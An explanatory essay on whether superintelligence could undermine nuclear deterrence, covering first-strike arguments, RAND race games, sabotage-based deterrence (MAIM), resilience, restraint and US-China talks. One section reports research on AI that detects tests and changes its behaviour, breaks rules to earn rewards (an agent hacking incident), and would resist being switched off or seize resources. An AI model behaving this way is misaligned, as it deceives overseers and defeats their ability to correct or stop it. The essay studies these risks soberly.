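Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would probably be enough to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they could be used. He expects better sensors and analysis to find even today's quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could enter the adversary's territory undetected, find its other nuclear weapons and sabotage them. Robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He adds that a superintelligence might also discover something nobody has imagined, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance.

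The argument is stronger because the methods reinforce each other. Sensors would reduce the number of hidden launchers, drones would destroy most of the rest, cyberattacks would delay the order to fire, and interceptors would stop the few remaining missiles. Fearon and Winter-Levy show that each task is very hard, but the attacker would not have to do any one of them perfectly. A billion automated engineers could also start work on defeating the rival's countermeasures as soon as those appeared.

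Pimpale reaches a similar conclusion without assuming robots. He thinks nuclear deterrence has lasted because the forces needed for a disarming strike would have cost too much. He also thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s by doing the engineering and paperwork. He notes that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make it easier for leaders to order.

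Pimpale's own figures suggest a saving smaller than tenfold. Research and administration account for 49 to 69 per cent of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI made this work free, costs would fall to between about a third and a half of their current level. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from parts and production, where engineers do some of the work but companies must also buy and assemble materials. Pimpale also supposes that a defender now spends $10 million on an interceptor for each $1 million missile. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's, and his example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold saving.

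The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are less certain than either. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), they accept that Aschenbrenner could be right but point out that nuclear weapons are simple and not networked, and that submarines hide in water that carries little usable information. They think AGI's effect on deterrence matters more than who builds it first. The winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but if it fails, one nuclear state could dictate terms to all the others.

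### What speed and scale would have to deliver

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI compressing decades of military research into a few years, and on the results being deployed before the rival responds. The present American lead over China is four to eight months. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence, will take three years to build, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers optimistic. Unless construction becomes several times faster or the lead several times longer, China would have a comparable AI before the United States had finished building what its own AI had designed.

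His argument also depends on production on an enormous scale. Using a thousand interceptors against each of 300 missiles would take 300,000 interceptors. The United States will probably need years to replace the interceptors it fired in 39 days of war with Iran. Robot factories that build more robot factories could make production on this scale possible, but a rival would see them by satellite.

The most plausible shortcut therefore needs little new hardware, such as software that finds launchers in data the leader already has, combined with a cyberattack. A lead of a few months could be long enough for this. But the leader would still have only its existing missiles and interceptors, and its president would have to risk losing several cities by relying on an untested system. Aschenbrenner's claim cannot be ruled out for a lead of several years over a rival with no advanced AI of its own.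 It is much weaker for the United States and China today.

### Danger without a winning strike

A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons might act long before anyone could destroy them. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened governments to let more officers launch nuclear weapons in case drones killed the president, or to build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. A weak state could also threaten to ruin the global climate by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own soil. Such measures would make deterrence harder to defeat but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

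In a crisis, fear of losing its nuclear weapons could lead a state to fire first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) warns that AI able to find hidden weapons could create this pressure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that this could happen even if the fear were unfounded. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that uncertainty could also have a benefit, since an attacker that cannot trust what it sees has less reason to strike. Doubt about whether an attack would succeed tends to restrain the stronger side, but a state that doubts its own weapons would survive tends to have more reason to strike first.

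### Could a leader win without attacking?

Nuclear weapons protect a country less well against coercion than against domination. Domination means being able to impose almost anything on a rival, including a new government, while coercion can aim at much less, such as a trade concession or a disputed island. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If China led in AGI, it could win such conflicts while American territory remained safe.

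The leading state might also try salami-slicing, which means making a series of demands that are each too small to justify nuclear war. Suppose its rival would accept a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war to avoid losing everything the leading state wants, and the leading state takes it in ten equal slices. If the rival runs a 1 per cent risk over each slice, the total risk is still almost 10 per cent, so slicing gains the leading state almost nothing. The strategy works only if the rival keeps deciding that the latest slice isn't worth any risk. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that nobody can reliably predict where a national leader will draw the line, because pride and domestic politics affect the choice.

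Wealth alone has seldom been enough to coerce nuclear states. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, roughly ten times the gap that counts as extreme in RAND's model of decisive economic advantage, and still cannot make it give up what it values most. Sanctions and cyberattacks have done little better. In the 1940s, the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to impose its will on the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack.

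Over decades, a leader might outgrow its rival. The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons when it dissolved, and the cost of competing with a richer opponent contributed to its collapse. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that Russia could face this again, since it has a large arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. On this view, nuclear weapons give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to improve its own AI and protect its forces. But the Soviet collapse had many domestic causes, and North Korea's government has survived far greater relative poverty, so a leader could not count on its rival collapsing.

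### Why small and ageing arsenals are more exposed

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would destroy all of them 82 per cent of the time if there were 20, but only 5 per cent if there were 300. Adding a defence that stops 90 per cent of single-warhead missiles would raise the attacker's chance of avoiding any retaliation from the 20 launchers to 98 per cent. A technology that is nearly useless against Russia could therefore disarm a smaller power.

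A state with many warheads can still be vulnerable to a first strike if it has few launchers. Britain relies entirely on submarines to deliver its nuclear weapons and normally keeps only one at sea. An attacker that could reliably find and destroy that submarine before it fired, and hit the rest in port, would face no other launchers.

As an arsenal ages, fewer of its launchers are ready to fire. If 60 of 100 launchers are out of action for repairs, an attacker's chance of destroying all the working ones rises from 37 to 67 per cent. Older submarines may also be noisier, and old command systems may contain flaws that AI can find. A state with weak industry might take years to fix these problems, while its rival could update its search software in weeks.

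Small arsenals have deterred in the past even when retaliation was uncertain. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled Chinese retaliation against a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found that retaliation was far from assured in each case. He concludes that China needs very little certainty of retaliation to deter effectively. But there is a minimum. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu notes that the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, when China had the bomb but little ability to retaliate.

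China is now better placed than the smaller nuclear powers to protect its arsenal. It has about 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, and the AI and factories to protect them better. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that China, Russia and the United States are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. A country with 20 launchers and no advanced AI could also build more launchers and decoys, but it might need a powerful ally to tell it that its old hiding places no longer worked.

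## How do states respond to a rival that might break out?

Nuclear weapons may stop the leader in AI from dominating its rivals, but those rivals could still go to war because they fear such a breakout, even if it is impossible.

### Why fear of a breakout can cause a war

A state that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. Suppose two equally strong states share something worth 100 points, such as influence over a region, and each holds half. One of them thinks there is a chance, q, that its rival will soon break out and take everything. If it fights today, it has an even chance of winning all 100 points, so it expects 50 points minus its losses from the war. If it waits, it expects 50 × (1 − q) points. If its losses from the war would be 20 points, fighting is the better choice once q exceeds 40 per cent.

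This calculation uses only what the state believes, so the state could attack to prevent a breakout that was never technically possible. The expected losses from war matter just as much. If they were 45 points, the state would have to be 90 per cent sure of the breakout to justify fighting, and above 50 points even certainty would not be enough. A full nuclear war would bring far greater losses than that, but leaders who expected a strike on data centres to stay limited might expect to lose much less.

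The rival could promise not to abuse its new power, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it had that power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Powell's finding that a shift in power can lead to war even between states with complete information about each other.

Leaders and thinkers have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it attacked neither China nor the Soviet Union.

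Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They add that a race would make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

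Researchers disagree about whether faster development adds to the danger. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster, while Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability by bringing clarity sooner. Earlier clarity would help only if states learned that no breakout was coming.

### RAND's two-country game

Fear can also make two states race when both would be better off if neither did. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this as a game between two identical countries, exactly one of which will build AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risks, without knowing the other's choice.

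- The country that builds AGI gets A. The other gets B, the value of adopting it later.
- If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.
- If either country accelerates, both pay c, the expected cost of dangers such as misuse, war or AI that nobody controls.

Suppose being first is worth A to a country and being second is worth B. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, where x is the chance that its rival is first anyway. On average it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it loses c by accelerating. If its rival is already accelerating, joining in raises its chance from x to 0.5, which is the same gain. So if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does.

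Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10. Accelerating alone then gains 0.3 × 80 = 24, or 14 after subtracting c. In the table below, the first number in each pair is Country 1's expected payoff.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If Country 2 keeps to the baseline, Country 1 gets 74 by accelerating rather than 60. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 50 by accelerating rather than 26. Country 2 reasons the same way, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would prefer the 60 they would get if both kept to the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

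If c rises to 30, accelerating alone yields only 54, so neither country has a reason to accelerate while both are holding back. But a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets 6, instead of the 30 it would get by accelerating too. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will. A shared belief that racing is dangerous would not be enough to prevent a race unless each side could check what the other was doing.

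The model may exaggerate this problem, because it applies the full harm as soon as one country accelerates, so a second racer adds no danger. If each racer added a harm of 30, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 0 by accelerating too and 6 by holding back, so it would hold back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that harm of this kind would change the game.

### What repeated play changes

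Governments can revise their choices as they learn what rivals are doing. In a second version of the game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, which has probability p, each country earns a payoff from ordinary progress: C if both hold back, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

The countries can follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each holds back until the other accelerates and then accelerates for good. Rearranging RAND's result, this keeps both countries at the baseline if

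c + (C − D) × p / (1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If ordinary progress brings the same benefit at either pace, the condition for restraint in the first example reduces to 10 > 24 × (1 − p). When AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, a country that cheats gains only 2.4 before its rival responds, and loses 10. Both countries therefore hold back, even though they would race if they had to choose only once.

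When the chance of AGI is 50 per cent a round, a country gains 12 by cheating and cooperation breaks down. Cooperation also breaks down if cheating is hard to detect. When the chance of AGI is 10 per cent a round, cooperation survives if countries notice cheating within five rounds, but not if they take six. Belief that AGI is close could therefore end an agreement that had worked for years.

Cooperation is easier if holding back also brings better results in the meantime (C above D and F), but companies may earn more by releasing new models quickly, which would make cooperation harder. If both countries knew in advance which round would be the last, they would race from the start. Neither could punish cheating in the last round, so both would race then, which would remove the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

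Abraham and colleagues leave out companies and other states, and assume that both countries have the same information, see the risks in the same way and place the same value on being first. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

### What people did in six crisis exercises

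RAND has also run an exercise, called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the American president on how to respond to a possible breakout. A facilitator played the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise.

In the first turn, intelligence agencies reported that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for direct government support.

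Participants had to judge whether to believe either claim. Their recommendations depended largely on what they thought AGI was and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China or speed up American companies, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

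Participants often supported investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a claimed breakthrough would give its owner a lasting lead.

Girven describes the purpose of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". The six discussions tested only American reactions, and they cannot show how often a real government would choose each option. The scenario's $200 billion would also stand out less today, because annual American spending on data centres and their equipment is now more than four times as large. A real Chinese programme might therefore be harder to tell apart from ordinary investment.

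### Race to win

If being first brings a decisive advantage, the simplest response is to get there first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A long lead would leave time to make AI safe. As Rendall and colleagues describe Aschenbrenner's plan, the lead would also let the United States oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

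Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would not wait for this to happen. Satellites could see a huge American project, rivals could attack it, and a large share of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The project would have to escape sabotage, stay ahead of China, keep control of AI that was rapidly improving itself, and then produce a weapon good enough to dominate. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be only 24 per cent.

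Aschenbrenner can answer that holding back would leave the prize to a rival. If China raced anyway, American restraint would produce the worst result in RAND's game, 26 points against 74. A government with superintelligence might also make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider that fear reasonable, but they point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They also note that the Trump administration has shown little interest in the safety regime the plan depends on.

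This is a good answer if China is already racing, but a poor one if an American race would cause China to start.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that racing creates three dangers. The United States could lose, it could provoke a war, or people could lose control of the AI itself, in which case no country would win.

Rendall and colleagues explain that developers train AI by rewarding its behaviour without knowing why it behaves that way. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. Some systems can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. As evidence that AI already breaks rules to earn rewards, Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

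A superintelligence could harm people without hating them. It might use resources they depend on, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control such a system to small children trying to control an adult.

A race would leave less time to solve this problem and would take money and researchers away from it. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together. The least cautious project could decide the outcome for everyone. If ten projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would make that mistake.

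The likelihood of a loss of control is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey is old by the field's standards, and an AI that seeks power may still fail to get it.

Even leaders who accept the danger might race. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere.

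### Threaten to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose preventing a breakout through deterrence. A major power has little reason to start a project aimed at dominance if it expects rivals to disable it. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

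They most want to prevent a project that could set off an intelligence explosion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that matches top researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year.

A state could respond in stages:

- Spies would find out what the rival was building.
- Hackers or insiders would secretly damage training data, software or chips.
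- Open cyberattacks would disrupt the power or cooling of data centres.
- Missiles could destroy data centres if everything else failed, though the authors think this would probably be unnecessary.

Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and could push total costs to several hundred billion dollars. To keep sabotage from turning into a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each stage of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

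The RAND strategist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Spies would probably not know enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The threat might also lead a state to speed up its AI development, hoping to become too powerful to attack before its rival acted. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that the prize is so large that states would race for it rather than accept a stalemate.

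Mazarr's deeper criticism is that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM would require each side to be constantly ready to do so.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that sabotage does not have to destroy everything. Several two-month delays could erase an American lead of four to eight months. Training runs are also unpredictable, so a saboteur could hide its work among ordinary failures and avoid a public crisis.

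But secrecy weakens deterrence, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve. It might also mistake a bug for an attack and retaliate. And if developers need less computing power than outsiders assume, as Anthropic says of its own models, spies may struggle to identify the right data centre. MAIM therefore looks better suited to delaying one conspicuous project than to keeping a stable peace for years.

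### Prepare to withstand a rival's lead

A state could also prepare to survive a rival pulling ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, describes a strategy in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals introduced them. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

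Mazarr proposes a similar approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Data centres would be hidden, dispersed or defended, and the people who run power grids, water systems and emergency services would practise working through disruption. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. An attacker could then never be sure of escaping retaliation.

Both ideas are weak against a true breakout. A state can spread out its data centres and keep spare transformers, but it cannot prepare for a weapon that nobody has imagined. Resilience would also do little to stop a rival from building AI that escaped human control. Hardening data centres could even increase tension. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours of it might look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

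Mazarr answers that a sudden, complete breakout is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. A state would then face a series of separate dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism or attacks on the power grid, and resilience would help against most of them. Better-protected infrastructure would be useful even if his forecast is wrong, unlike a race or an attack on a rival's laboratories.

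### Show restraint and reassure

If fear causes the danger, the leading state can try to reduce that fear. Patell and Guest explore how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They argue that this would serve American interests, since a preventive war would do the United States severe harm even if it won.

Cheap promises would not achieve much, because an aggressive government would make them too. Patell and Guest consider several ways to add weight to a promise:

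- Public commitments would damage a government's reputation if it broke them.
- The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI should behave.
- The United States could remove the most threatening abilities from its AI, or build AI that refused to help destroy another state.

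Nearly all of these have two problems. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a government that can dominate the world. And even if current leaders are sincere, power may change them, or their successors may not be sincere. Patell and Guest add that nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and that China could not easily rule out a secret, less restrained system.

They reply that complete trust would be necessary only if China were certain of the threat. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China's government. Suppose Chinese leaders put these chances at 80, 70 and 80 per cent. The combined chance is about 45 per cent, above the 40 per cent at which war became attractive in the example at the start of this section. If reassurance lowered only the last figure, to 60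 per cent, the combined chance would fall to about 34 per cent and waiting would be the better choice. Reassurance might also be needed only until China caught up.

These figures are invented, but the argument holds as long as China's doubts are real. It would fail if China saw clear signs of a breakout, so the United States would have to begin well before then.

### How the responses compare

| Response | If one state suddenly pulls far ahead | If progress is gradual |
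|---|---|---|
| Race to win | The winner might dominate or lose control of its AI | Each side spends more, and leads keep disappearing |
| Threaten sabotage | It could work if spies recognised the project in time | States might risk war over ordinary research |
| Prepare to withstand | Retaliation might survive, but unknown weapons could defeat it | It protects against many smaller dangers |
| Restraint | Promises are least believable when they matter most | Rivals have time to check and respond |

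Some of these responses undermine each other. Sabotage deters only if data centres stay vulnerable, which resilience tries to prevent, and a government that announces a race for dominance will struggle to reassure anyone. Restraint and resilience are much more compatible, and Mazarr combines them by proposing that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. This combination seems the best starting point while the American lead is only months, though it offers the least protection if a breakout comes quickly.

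### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

China's companies are competing to build better models, but there is little public evidence that its government has begun an all-out race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing in this way "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American technology companies, which benefit from the story, have done much of the lobbying around it.

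According to Mazarr, most reports say that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which applying it widely matters as much as having the best model. These experts also expect open models to give China long-term influence over how the world uses AI. Abraham and colleagues likewise suggest that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about being first.

This evidence is limited because a government planning a secret programme would not announce it, and the chips and power stations that support wide adoption could also support a race to AGI. Some people in China have also begun to talk about superintelligence.

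Each government may also wrongly assume that the other's companies act for the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best players of the board game Go, as an extension of American power. American officials could make the same mistake about Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot.

RAND's game shows how American fear of a Chinese race could start one, even if China would prefer that neither side race. Suppose China values coming second at 80 instead of 20, because it expects to adopt AI well whoever builds it, and the other numbers stay the same as in the first example. China would hold back if the United States did, because it would expect 90 from holding back and 86 from accelerating alone. But the United States still values second place at 20, so it would accelerate. China would then accelerate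 too, because it would expect 80 from accelerating and 74 from holding back.

President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and says that the United States is ahead. But the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that his administration repeatedly loosened controls on powerful chips, though it tightened other controls in November 2026.

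### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have one narrow understanding to build on. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, especially a weaker one that was losing ground.

Cooperation on AI safety still seemed to be at an early stage in October 2026, five months after the May summit. Rendall and colleagues were still recommending, as "an important first step", that existing international forums on AI safety bring in Chinese experts. Their recommendation does not show what American and Chinese officials may have discussed in private.

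An agreement to limit AI development would be much harder to reach than an exchange of experts. Abraham and colleagues conclude that neither side will hold back for long unless it can check that the other is doing the same. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so even strict monitoring of large data centres might work only for a time.

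Safety research is probably an easier place to start, since neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could similarly share methods for controlling AI without first trusting its rival. But it would have to choose them carefully, because some techniques that make AI safer also make it more useful, and sharing them could speed up the race.
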